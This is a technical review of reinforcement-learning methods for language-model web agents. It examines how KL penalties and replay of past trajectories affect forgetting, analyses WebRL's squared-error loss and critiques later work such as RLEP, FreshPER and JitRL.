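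On three sets of five tasks, average success rose from 57% to 81%, from 56% to 93% and from 83% to 90%. Forgetting averaged 0.3 and 1.0 points on the first two sets, and on the third the earlier tasks improved by 2.4 points. Success on tasks left out of training also rose, by 3 to 6 points. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to weights with high Fisher information, reduced learning, reaching only 66% on the first set compared with 81% for plain training.

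The team then removed one ingredient at a time on that set.

| Training | Final success | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, on-policy RL and LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| SFT instead of RL | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| Small network of 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that low forgetting requires all three ingredients, but the evidence for LoRA is less clear than it appears in the table. The run without LoRA kept the same learning rate, which was 20 times what Lai and colleagues used to train all of a model's weights. Its success rate ended far below the starting 57%, so the run may have collapsed because its steps were too large.

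Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with *RL Forgets!*. In all five training tasks used for the table, the robot has to put a black bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's starting position differs. The model could already do this more than half the time, so it didn't need to change much, and practising one task may have helped with the others. Hu and colleagues found equally low forgetting with other robots, simulators and task orders, and over a sequence of 30 tasks, but all of these involved manipulating objects. A web agent moving from shopping to writing database queries may have more in common with the *RL Forgets!* sequence.

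### Penalising changes on text the model writes itself

A penalty needs inputs that exercise the old abilities, and a language model can produce some of them itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, freeze a copy of the model before training and have it write text. During training on the new task, they add a penalty on that text:

new-task loss + λ KL(frozen copy || trained model)

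This is a forward KL in contexts that the old model reaches. It avoids two weaknesses of the usual RL penalty, which covers only new prompts and only text that the current actor writes. If the trained model stops doing something the old model used to do, the old model's samples still contain it, so the penalty rises.

In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. It completely lost each old task without the penalty, but lost none with self-generated text.

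Marek and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They prompted the frozen copy with only the marker that starts a document, and it generated general text such as research abstracts, stories and Python code. Penalising KL on these samples almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge while the model learned Verilog. The KL penalty worked equally well on text from another model's public training data. Training the model to imitate that text instead caused more forgetting than using no protection, probably because the text was itself new material to learn.

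The method has a limit when the model has no spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on an extreme 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English at any penalty setting the team tried. Larger models and those trained on less data could improve at Spanish while keeping their English. The team also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary training with a low learning rate, so LoRA's benefit in the robot experiments may not carry over to language models.

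Marek and colleagues used supervised training for the new tasks, not RL, and their models had at most about 1 billion parameters. Supervised training causes more forgetting than RL, so the penalty had more to prevent than it would in an RL run. The choice of starting text would also matter for a web agent. A model given only a start marker writes documents and code. Such text may help preserve general knowledge, but it would rarely include searches of an online shop. To protect that skill, the developer would have to run the frozen agent on old shopping tasks and apply the penalty to the resulting trajectories.

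## An update rule that can learn from old trajectories: WebRL

A developer can also keep old skills in training by saving trajectories from earlier phases, such as those an agent produced while learning to shop, and training on them again. But the probability ratios that correct for old data become unusable when the data are several phases old.

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the ratios by turning the KL penalty into a target probability for each action. (A different team, also led by a Qi, wrote the DPPO paper.) WebRL came out in November 2024 and was presented at ICLR 2025. It is an early system for training web agents online, meaning on attempts the agent makes during training, and its base models, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, are now old. Its update rule is still useful to study because a single loss handles both the KL constraint and the replayed data.

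### One phase of training

Training starts with SFT on demonstrations from WebArena-Lite, which has 1,186 training examples and 165 test tasks on copies of five websites: a forum, GitLab, a map, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. The SFT model then attempts the training tasks. Successful trajectories go into a replay buffer, and the instructions it failed go into a failure set. Eight phases follow, each with the same steps:

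1. GPT-4o writes new tasks modelled on those in the failure set, and a filter removes any that the websites don't support, until 500 remain.
2. The agent attempts the new tasks.
3. A learned reward model labels each attempt a success or a failure.
4. The actor and the critic, a second network that estimates the agent's prospects at each step, train on the new attempts and on selected successes from the replay buffer.
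5. New successes join the buffer, and new failures join the failure set. The updated actor becomes the reference for the next phase.

WebRL prompts GPT-4o to write tasks that are similar in difficulty to the originals and reuse their names of places, users and products. Some new tasks are clearer versions of failed ones. For example, a vague request for sales figures "for the year" led to a task that specified a yearly interval in the report. Three different prompts produced final success rates between 40.6% and 43.6%, so the exact wording had little effect.

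The new tasks have no automatic check, so the method needs a reward model. This 8-billion-parameter model takes the instruction, the agent's actions and the final page as input, and outputs yes or no for whether the agent completed the task. Qi and colleagues trained it on about 12,200 examples, using WebArena-Lite's checks to label the attempts. The model matched those checks on 80.8% of the benchmark's test data and matched human labels on 79.4% of 100 sampled attempts. GPT-4-Turbo, given the same inputs, scored 71.9% and 71.2%.

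Even if the reward model is 80% accurate, many of the trajectories stored as successes may be failures. Suppose the agent succeeds in 100 of 500 attempts, and the reward model mislabels 20% of successes and 20% of failures. It then accepts 80 successes and 80 failures, so half the trajectories it adds to the buffer are failures. If the agent succeeds in 200 of the 500 attempts, that share falls to 27%.

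### From the optimal policy to a loss

For an action a in a context s (the instruction, the current page and the agent's past actions), the closed-form optimum from earlier is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( Q*(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

Q* is the best net score the agent can expect after the action, and V*(s) = β log Z(s) is the best it can expect before choosing one. Taking logarithms gives

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a)

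A* is the advantage of the action for an agent that behaves optimally under the penalty. WebRL fits the actor π to this equation by squared error:

loss = E[ ( β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − A(s,a) )² ]

A is an estimate of A*, and E is an average over the trajectories in the training data. With exact values of A*, the optimal policy makes the error zero for every action, whichever policy produced the data. The loss therefore doesn't need a probability ratio to correct for old data. The choice of data still matters, because the actor gets no direct signal about actions missing from the data, and an actor that cannot match every target will fit the common ones best.

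To estimate A at step t of an attempt that ends at step T, WebRL combines the critic's view of the next step with the final outcome:

A = λ( r + γV(next) − V(now) ) + (1 − λ)( γ^(T−t) R − V(now) )

Here r is the immediate reward, R is the final reward of 0 or 1, V is the critic's estimate, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The discount γ = 0.9 makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after the agent clicks to apply the size filter, and the attempt ends five steps later. With equal weights, the click's advantage is about 0.17 if the attempt succeeds and −0.13 if it fails. Unlike in GRPO, the click gets some credit even in a failed attempt.

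### What the gradient does

Gradient descent on this loss moves the actor in the direction

2β [ A − β log( π / π_ref ) ] ∇log π

The first term in the brackets raises or lowers the action's probability according to its advantage. The second pulls the probability back towards the reference policy.

| Advantage | Actor's probability, compared with the reference | Push from the advantage | Pull from the KL term | Combined effect |
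|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Lower | Up | Up | Rises |
| Positive | Higher | Up | Down | Moves towards the target |
| Negative | Higher | Down | Down | Falls |
| Negative | Lower | Down | Up | Moves towards the target |

The two terms cancel when the actor's probability equals π_ref exp(A/β). Suppose the reference uses the size filter with probability 0.2 and the estimated advantage of doing so is 0.5. With β = 1, the target probability is 0.33. Replaying the trajectory many times won't push the probability beyond that. An ordinary policy gradient would keep raising it as long as the advantage stayed positive.

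With β = 0.1, the target is 29.7, but a probability can't exceed 1. Even if the actor always uses the filter, the penalty is only 0.1 × ln 5, or 0.16, which is too small to balance the advantage of 0.5. For this action, the penalty is too small at any β below about 0.31. Negative advantages don't have this problem, because their targets always lie between zero and the reference's probability. An advantage of −0.5 gives a target of 0.12 with β = 1 and 0.001 with β = 0.1.

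The limit also applies only within a phase. If the advantage stayed at 0.5 and the actor reached its target in each phase, resetting the reference between phases would raise the target from 0.33 in the first phase to 0.54 in the second and 0.90 in the third. In practice, the advantage should shrink as the critic learns to predict success.

β also multiplies the whole gradient. With plain gradient steps, cutting β from 1 to 0.1 would make the push from a given advantage ten times smaller, as well as weakening the constraint. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam largely cancel this effect because they divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If the software also caps the size of the gradient, though, a larger β will trigger the cap more often. Dividing the loss by 2β removes the problem and, apart from a constant, leaves

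E[ (β/2) ( log( π / π_ref ) )² − A log π ]

The first term is β times the k2 estimator, and the second is an ordinary advantage-weighted update. So on fresh data, WebRL initially behaves much like a policy gradient with a k2 penalty in the loss.

### Using an estimated advantage in place of A*

The estimate of 0.5 in the size-filter example could not have been the true A* with β = 0.1, because π* cannot exceed 1 and so A* for that action can be at most 0.16. WebRL's critic estimates the reward that the data-generating policies tend to get, whereas V* is the best score available after penalties and depends on β.

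A page with only two actions shows how much this matters. One action always leads to success and the other always to failure, and the reference picks the successful one 20% of the time. A critic that predicts the reference's average reward outputs 0.2, so the advantages are 0.8 for the successful action and −0.2 for the other, whatever the value of β. The last column gives the policy that minimises WebRL's loss with those advantages, on data from the reference.

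| β | A* (right, wrong) | Optimal chance of the right action | Chance after fitting the ordinary advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, −0.30 | 40% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.16, −0.84 | 99.98% | 91% |

The ordinary advantage is a good substitute at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1, although the resulting policy errs toward caution. The penalty restrains the policy in this example because the data contain both actions, so lowering the wrong action's probability too far also increases the loss. On a real website, the agent may have tried only one action in a given context, and then there are no data on another action to offset the update directly.

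Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, analyse this loss for single responses when all the data come from the reference. They show that the policy it favours satisfies

log ρ + τρ = A/β

where ρ is the new probability divided by the reference's, and τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When τ is positive, the extra term holds back large increases, which is why the table shows 91% instead of 99.98%. They argue that this caution helps explain why such losses work well on old data. When τ is negative, the policy becomes more aggressive than the usual optimum and more likely to collapse.

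The sign of τ depends on the baseline subtracted from the reward. In an ordinary policy gradient, changing the baseline affects only the noise, but here it changes the policy that training aims at. This matters for WebRL because its critic also learns from a replay buffer of successes. Suppose ten fresh attempts from similar pages include two successes, and the buffer adds four more. The critic's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.43, and the advantages become 0.57 for a success and −0.43 for a failure. On the same reference data, the fitted chance of the right action at β = 1 rises from 38% to 44%, which is above the optimum of 40%.

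Qi and colleagues give an argument that training with the substitute advantage still improves the policy. They treat the old and new data as if a single mixed policy had produced them, and use that policy's values to define a better one. The argument has several weak points:

- It uses values that include the KL penalty, but the advantage formula contains only the task reward.
- The improved policy in the proof has probabilities that add up to more than 1 unless the mixed policy is already optimal. Rescaling them repairs the proof, but the loss does no such rescaling.
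- It assumes that the actor closely matches the improved policy.
- It assumes that adding past successes cannot make the mixed policy worse than the current one. False labels from the reward model can break this assumption, and so can successes that were due to luck.

In an experiment, the agent performed better when the critic learned from both fresh and replayed trajectories than when it learned from fresh ones alone. This result supports using replayed trajectories in practice, though it doesn't support the proof.

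Another option is to estimate V* directly, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does for reasoning problems with a similar squared loss. One estimate is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over several attempts at the same prompt. To estimate V* this way at every click, a web agent would need to restart several times from the same page, with the same shopping basket and login session.

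### Why not PPO, DPO or advantage-weighted regression?

The WebRL team's objection to PPO was cost. PPO needs a large supply of fresh attempts, and collecting them from websites is slow.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula for the optimum but learns from pairs of outputs, one better than the other, so it needs neither a critic nor an explicit reward. For a web agent, each pair would ideally contain two actions taken from the same page. Such pairs are hard to collect because the agent often cannot undo its first action and try the second.

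Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) can use old data, but it trains the actor to imitate every recorded action with weight exp(A/β), which is always positive. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of −0.5 gets a weight of 0.61, so training still makes it more likely unless a better action from the same context outweighs it. WebRL's loss directly lowers the probability of such an action. AWR also keeps the actor close to the policy that produced the data, while WebRL keeps it close to a chosen reference policy.

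These arguments are mostly theoretical, since the main results include AWR but not PPO or DPO. Qi and colleagues also compared their squared error with fitting the actor to π* by KL divergence, which gives a loss like AWR's. Squared error worked better, but the squared-error run used the replay buffer while the KL run used only data from the reference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

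In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already used nearly the same squared loss to train chat models of up to 7 billion parameters, with the initial model as a fixed reference. They used ordinary advantages and assumed that the normalising constant was about 1, which is accurate when advantages are small compared with β. Their models scored higher than models trained with PPO on the same number of samples and were less prone to sudden drops in performance. WebRL's contribution was to apply the loss to web agents, with a new reference in each phase, replayed successes and tasks generated from failures.

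### Results on WebArena-Lite

The table gives success rates on the 165 test tasks. Filtered imitation trains only on the better attempts. DigiRL is an earlier online method for agents that operate devices, and the team adapted it to websites.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| SFT | 20.6% | 22.4% |
| Filtered imitation | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| AWR | 28.5% | 27.9% |
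| DigiRL | 30.3% | 31.5% |
| WebRL | 42.4% | 43.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 17.6% with a simple prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 23.0% after SFT and 49.1% with WebRL. The abstract in the conference proceedings (Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the WebRL score as 47.3%.

With Llama-3.1-8B, WebRL completed 20 more tasks than DigiRL, a difference that chance alone is unlikely to explain. WebRL also beat every baseline in tests with four random seeds. But its lead is little evidence about the loss, because much of the gap seems to come from the supply of tasks. AWR and filtered imitation used only the data from WebRL's first phase, and DigiRL trained for eight rounds on that phase's tasks. DigiRL improved considerably when it also received new tasks, and WebRL without new tasks was only slightly better than DigiRL.

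The agent also got worse at some tasks during training, despite the KL constraint and the replay buffer. Success on map tasks rose at first and then fell in later phases, and success on GitLab fell slightly. Qi and colleagues suspect a trade-off with the two shop sites, where the agent was improving quickly.

Later work indicates how precise the scores are. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested the public Llama-3.1-8B version of WebRL and measured a score of 38.8%, which is six fewer tasks completed than in the original result. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of all 165 tasks, found that exact text matching, answer formatting and when an agent stops can change the score without changing what the agent achieved.

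### Web agents since WebRL

Newer agents work from screenshots on live websites and do much better, though their scores come from different benchmarks. In *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), a simple policy-gradient method with nearly 300,000 training tasks raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites absent from training. Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. On the same benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter agent in *RMSWeb* (2026) scored 36.6% before training, 59.4% after SFT and 66.4% after RL.

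Fresh attempts have also become much easier to collect, which weakens the original case against on-policy methods. WebRL generated 4,000 new tasks over its eight phases. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 attempts for their agent, and Bai and colleagues' system can gather 1,800 in half an hour with 24 H100 processors. A team with that capacity can discard old data after each update. Stored trajectories are still valuable when new attempts are hard to collect, or when the agent no longer practises the tasks on which it learned a skill.

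## How the constraint strength changes what replayed experience contributes

Replay and a KL penalty can both help an agent keep old skills. Replay brings old situations back into the training data, while the penalty limits how far any data, old or new, can move the actor from the reference policy. Whether the two support each other or conflict depends on β and on what the reference policy can still do.

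### How replay and the penalty interact

Suppose a web agent learned in its first phase to use a shop's size filter 90% of the time. Two phases later, after practising other tasks, it uses the filter only 30% of the time, and the trainer makes this policy the new reference, as WebRL does. The replay buffer holds an old success in which the agent used the filter, and the estimated advantage of using it is 0.5. WebRL's loss sets each action's target probability to π_ref exp(A/β), so β determines how much of the habit replay can restore in one phase.

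| β | Target for using the filter |
|---|---|
| 10 | 32% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.1 | No limit below 100% |

Replay barely helps here when the penalty is strong, because the reference policy has already lost most of the habit. If the reference were the policy from the end of the first phase, the penalty would pull the agent back towards 90% on that page, so a larger β would help.

Replay also lets the penalty preserve behavior on earlier tasks. WebRL computes its loss on replayed pages as well as new ones, so while the agent learns to use GitLab, the penalty discourages changes in how it acts on old shopping pages. Marek and colleagues' penalty on text the model writes itself works on the same principle.

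A KL penalty can make replay safer to train on. It slows the actor's drift, so stored trajectories stay closer to what the current actor would do.

### Which old actions WebRL replays

When Qi and colleagues stored failures as well as successes in WebRL's buffer, the agent improved more slowly and less steadily. They explain that a failed attempt often contains correct actions, and that the final reward of 0 tends to give those actions a negative advantage. Replaying the attempt then trains the agent to avoid them.

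Before each phase's training, WebRL also filters the stored actions by their perplexity under the latest actor. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each token. WebRL keeps actions with a perplexity between 1/0.95 and 1/0.5, which means an average token probability between 0.5 and 0.95. For a 20-token action, this corresponds to a probability between about one in a million and 36% of producing the whole action. WebRL limits replayed data to twice the amount of new data, so up to two-thirds of a phase's training data can be old.

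Qi and colleagues tested the filter in the first phase, starting from an agent that completed 20.6% of the 165 test tasks.

| Average token probability of replayed actions | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 29.1% | 48 |
| Above 0.95 (very familiar) | 27.9% | 46 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 31.5% | 52 |
| Below 0.5 (unfamiliar) | 23.0% | 38 |

Unfamiliar actions were clearly the least useful. This makes sense because a token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability, so a token with probability 0.97 hardly changes the model, while one with probability 0.1 changes it a lot and can disturb other behaviour. But the filter beat unfiltered replay by only four tasks, which could easily be chance. The bands may also have contained different amounts of data.

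WebRL's filter partly replaces the KL penalty. The latest actor is also the reference for the new phase, so the filter removes old actions that are unlikely under the reference before the penalty has any effect. The drawback is that it also removes examples of skills the agent has almost lost. If the agent's average token probability for an old action has fallen to 0.3, WebRL no longer replays that action, although it may be the one the agent most needs to practice. *ARMOR*'s reference samples, by contrast, help the actor recover methods it has almost stopped using.

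### The sweep over β

Qi and colleagues trained agents for one phase with β set to 0.01, 0.1, 1, 2, 5 or 10, with and without the replay buffer. Success rates were between about 20% and 32%. With β = 0.01, the agent did badly whether or not it used the buffer. Without the buffer, the success rate rose with β at first, then fell at values of about 1 and above. With the buffer, the success rate stayed high even at the largest values.

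In the sweep, replay reduced the harm from a large β. Success stayed high when β rose from 1 to 10, but this does not show that the increase made the agent better. The evidence is therefore weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that a larger KL constraint improves performance when the agent trains on past experience.

The data are also limited. The 12-point range is a difference of 20 tasks on a single benchmark of 165, where a success rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Qi and colleagues repeated their main run but report no repeats of the sweep.

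WebRL attributes the poor results at β = 0.01 to overfitting, on the grounds that such a weak penalty lets the agent adapt too closely to the current data. But a small β also shrinks the method's updates, so if the optimiser did not cancel this effect, the agent may instead have learned very little. The lowest scores in the sweep are close to the 20.6% at which training started, which fits either explanation. Measuring the KL from the reference would distinguish them, because an overfitted agent would have moved much further from it than an undertrained one.

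### Why a strong penalty might do less harm with replay

Qi and colleagues suggest that replay allows more frequent and more diverse updates, so the agent keeps improving even under a strong penalty.

The number of updates alone is an unlikely explanation. Suppose 500 attempts average ten actions each and each action is one training example. With WebRL's batch size of 128, a single pass over the new data takes about 39 updates, and adding the maximum amount of old data raises this to about 117. But at β = 10, the target probability for an action with an advantage of 0.5 is only 5% above its probability under the reference policy. The agent's policy needs to change very little, so extra updates should matter less than they would at a small β.

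Replay more plausibly helps by making the training data more diverse. A strong penalty still permits useful improvement because small changes to each action compound. If each of ten successive actions becomes 5% more likely, the whole sequence becomes about 65% more likely, which would raise a success rate of 20% to about 33%. This requires training data that cover most of the pages the agent will visit. New attempts alone may cover too few of them, and replay adds more.

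Several other explanations fit the same result:

- Replay changes the balance of successes and failures. If a quarter of the 500 new attempts succeed, a quarter of the actions in the new data come from successes. Adding twice as much data from successful trajectories raises this share to three-quarters. It also raises the critic's estimates, which changes the advantages of the new attempts.
- The old successes may have more reliable labels. An 80%-accurate reward model labels the new attempts, whereas the first phase's buffer comes from tasks with human demonstrations and programmed checks.
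- The old tasks may resemble the test more closely. They come from WebArena-Lite's own training set, while GPT-4o wrote the new ones.

The sweep cannot separate these explanations. It also covers only the first phase, when the agent has no skills from earlier RL phases to forget, so it doesn't test replay where it should matter most. WebRL's pseudocode starts the buffer with the human demonstrations used for SFT, but in the accompanying description, the SFT model generates the first successes. Either way, the replayed data are close to what the reference model has just learned.

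### Eight phases with and without each component

Qi and colleagues ran a second set of experiments for all eight phases, long enough for forgetting to occur. In these, they removed the KL term, the replay buffer, or both.

| | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| With the KL term | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| Without the KL term | 33–35% | 20.0% |

Replay added 13 to 18 points, while the KL term added 5 to 10. The KL term, which penalizes divergence from the previous phase's policy, was not enough on its own to preserve what the agent had learned. Without replay, performance still fell over the phases, although more slowly than with neither.

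The KL term added 4.8 points without replay and 8 to 10 points with it, so the KL term and replay together did 3 to 5 points better than the sum of their separate effects. This is the best evidence that they reinforce each other, but it is weak, because the standard error of that extra gain would be about 7 points if the four scores had independent errors. Testing every agent on the same tasks removes some of this error, but chance differences between training runs add to it.

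The runs without the KL term used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with the critic's estimate as a baseline. Apart from a factor of 2β, their gradient is WebRL's without the pull towards the reference, so the comparison isolates the penalty better than the change of method suggests. But these runs also had no probability ratios or clipping to control the effect of old data, so clipping might have achieved some of the 8 to 10 points that the KL term gained with replay.

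The experiments also compare only one strength of the KL term with no KL term, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty would have preserved more old skills over eight phases. The published table of training settings does not list β for these runs.

### RLEP: replaying answers from a better policy

Later replay methods often drop the KL term. In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 400 steps. They then had the trained model answer each question 64 times, and stored the correct answers to every question it got right at least twice. Finally, they restarted training from the original model, adding two stored answers to every group of 16 new ones.

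| Test | Best accuracy without replay | Best accuracy with replay |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.0% | 82.2% |

Replay also sped up training. On AIME 2024, the second run matched the first run's best score after 135 steps instead of 380. The 135 steps don't include the first run, which has to finish before there is anything to replay. The final gain of 1.7 points is about half a question on a 30-question test, and the team reports no repeat runs. Like Qi and colleagues, they found no benefit from storing failures.

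RLEP's objective has clipping but no KL penalty. GRPO partly limits the influence of replay by computing advantages within each group, so stored correct answers have less effect on questions the model already answers well. If all 16 new answers are wrong, each of the two stored answers gets an advantage of 2.8. If half the new answers are right, this falls to 0.9, and if all are right, it is zero.

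A penalty towards the original model would probably conflict with replay as RLEP uses it. The stored answers come from a policy that 400 steps of RL have already moved away from the original model, and replaying them is meant to help the actor reach that policy faster. With a large enough β, the penalty for reaching it would outweigh the reward for a correct answer. In WebRL, by contrast, much of the replayed data comes from earlier versions of the actor. RLEP's results therefore can't show what β should be when replay is meant to prevent forgetting. They also cover only mathematics.

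### Discounting older trajectories

The most direct advice on combining the two comes from Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, who recommend turning the KL penalty off when training uses replay. (A different team, also led by a Ma, wrote the online refiner paper.) Their method, FreshPER, adapts prioritised replay, which samples important trajectories more often than others. The priority of a trajectory is

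( |reward| + ε ) × exp( −age / τ )

where ε is a small constant, age is the number of training steps since the agent produced the trajectory, and τ sets how quickly old trajectories lose priority. The chance of sampling a trajectory is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.6. After each update on new data, the agent makes two more on replayed data.

The discount for age rests on a limit to the value of old data. If n samples come from an old policy, and the trainer corrects for this with probability ratios, the effective sample size is at most

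n exp( −KL(actor || old policy) )

When the KL between the current policy and the one that generated the data is 3 nats, 100 old trajectories are worth at most 5 new ones. At 20 nats, which is plausible for a long agent trajectory, a buffer of any realistic size is worth less than one new trajectory. In theory, a KL penalty should therefore help replay, because a policy that drifts less can use its old data for longer.

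Ma and colleagues assume that the KL grows in proportion to a trajectory's age, which gives the exponential discount. This assumption is reasonable if successive updates point in random directions. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the KL grows with the square of age, so trajectories should keep most of their value at first and then lose it quickly.

The table gives the best score each method reached during training. Scores are success rates except for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with scores from −1 to 3. NQ Search is question answering with a search engine, FrozenLake is navigation on a small grid, and GeoQA is geometry with diagrams.

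| Task | KL coefficient | No replay | Replay without age discount | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Search | 0.05–0.1 | 50.8% | 33.6% | 74.2% |
| FrozenLake, from images | 0.05–0.1 | 27.0% | 25.0% | 63.0% |
| GeoQA | 0.05–0.1 | 47.5% | 44.7% | 48.1% |
| AIME | 0 | 20.5% | 16.8% | 24.2% |
| FrozenLake, from text | 0 | 29.7% | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| Sokoban, simple | 0 | 0.49 | −0.91 | 2.30 |
| Sokoban, hard | 0 | −0.84 | −0.85 | −0.51 |

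Two of the three largest gains came from runs that kept the penalty, so these results do not support the advice to turn it off. Ma and colleagues report that setting the coefficient to 0 improved replay training, but they give no scores for the comparison. They chose this setting on text FrozenLake with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, where they also tightened the limit on advantages from 20 to 0.2 and removed a bonus for randomness. They kept the default penalty for NQ Search and the image tasks because larger models seemed less sensitive to these choices.

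Their explanation for the advice is also incomplete. They argue that penalising old trajectories suppresses useful learning because those trajectories are already far from the reference. But the penalty compares the current actor with the reference, and a trajectory's age does not by itself increase that difference. If their software used an uncorrected k3 estimator, a more likely problem is that it can produce huge gradients on old data. Either correcting the estimator or turning off the penalty would fix this.

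The evidence for the age discount also has problems. The settings list one random seed, and the runs without the discount used a correction for uneven sampling that the standard FreshPER runs did not, so the comparison changes two things. The discount also seems too mild to explain a jump from 25% to 63%. The image FrozenLake runs lasted at most 100 steps with τ = 500, so if age is measured in the same steps, the oldest trajectory was only 11% less likely to be sampled than a new one with the same reward. On text FrozenLake, what appears to be the same FreshPER setting scored 30.5% in the main results and 26.6% in an ablation, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

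### Past experience without training

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, keep the model's weights fixed and apply past experience while the agent is working. Their method, JitRL, stores each situation with the action taken and the reward that followed, as estimated by a language model that reviews the attempt. When the agent reaches a new page, JitRL retrieves similar situations. The average return over all of them estimates the value of the page, and the average for each action shows whether that action did better or worse. JitRL then multiplies each action's probability by exp(A/β) and rescales, which is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty towards the unchanged model. (Li and colleagues define β as the inverse of the penalty's weight, so their β is 1/β here.)

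Suppose JitRL retrieves four similar shopping pages. The agent used the size filter on two of them, with returns of 0.8 and 0.6, and typed a search on the other two, with returns of 0.2 and 0. The average return is 0.4, so the filter has an advantage of 0.3 and the search −0.3. β directly sets how much the agent relies on this memory, and a smaller β makes it rely on it more. If the unchanged model uses the filter 20% of the time and types a search otherwise, JitRL raises the filter's share to 31% with β = 1 and to 99% with β = 0.1.

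JitRL scored 60.0% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 46.1% for the released 70-billion-parameter WebRL model. But JitRL used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its score is for the fifth attempt at each task, when its memory could include the earlier attempts. A stricter test on the full WebArena benchmark allowed only memories from other tasks. In that test, adding memory raised the same model's success rate from 36.4% to 55.0% on the forum site but only from 37.3% to 38.7% on GitLab.

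Another comparison used the same memories in two ways. Using them to adjust the probabilities gave 52.3% on the shop administration site and 57.6% on the forum, while adding them to the prompt gave 48.4% and 54.6%. The KL-based formula therefore seems to be a good way to use past experience as well as a limit on its effect.

JitRL never changes the model's weights, so it cannot cause catastrophic forgetting, and clearing the memory restores the original agent. Its main limitation is that it can only choose among actions the model already proposes. A developer could change β to test how much weight to give past experience, without retraining the model. The best value might not carry over to training, where an update from one replayed action can also change the agent's behaviour on unrelated pages.

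### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of these three later methods was tested at different values of β both with and without replay. RLEP has no KL term, and FreshPER's coefficient changes along with the model and task. In JitRL, β has no effect without a memory, because there are no advantages to apply. WebRL's one-phase sweep therefore remains the most direct evidence, though an experiment to test the interaction between β and replay would need to differ from it in several ways.

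The agent should train through several phases with substantially different tasks, such as shopping, then GitLab, then maps. Every run should use the policy from the end of the previous phase as its reference. The runs should cover β values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, each with and without replay. Training should use the rescaled form of WebRL's loss, which also works at β = 0.

Three more sets of runs at β = 10 would test explanations of why replay makes a strong penalty less harmful. Each set would replace the replayed data with something that provides only one of replay's possible benefits.

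| In place of replay | What it would mean if this worked equally well |
|---|---|
| Extra passes over the new attempts | Replay helps by adding updates |
| The same number of extra successes on the new tasks | Replay helps by adding successes |
| Old pages with only the KL part of the loss | Replay helps by letting the penalty act on old pages |

After each phase, the developer would measure success on the new task, on every earlier task, and on abilities that no phase trained. The developer would also measure the KL from the reference on new and old pages, to check whether the penalty was restraining the agent where restraint was needed. To test forgetting fairly, the developer should compare checkpoints with equal success on the new task.

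The experiment would also need many more runs than existing studies use. Suppose repeated training runs have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction between β and replay. Comparing only two values of β, each with and without replay, would then take about 12 runs per combination, or 48 in all, even with a test large enough to measure each agent precisely. That is feasible with a small model on simulated websites but expensive with a large agent on live ones.

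If the agent with replay learned new tasks equally well at β = 1 and β = 10 but forgot less at 10, developers would have a reason to raise β when they add a replay buffer. If its performance on both new and old tasks were the same at the two values, replay would only make the choice of β less critical.
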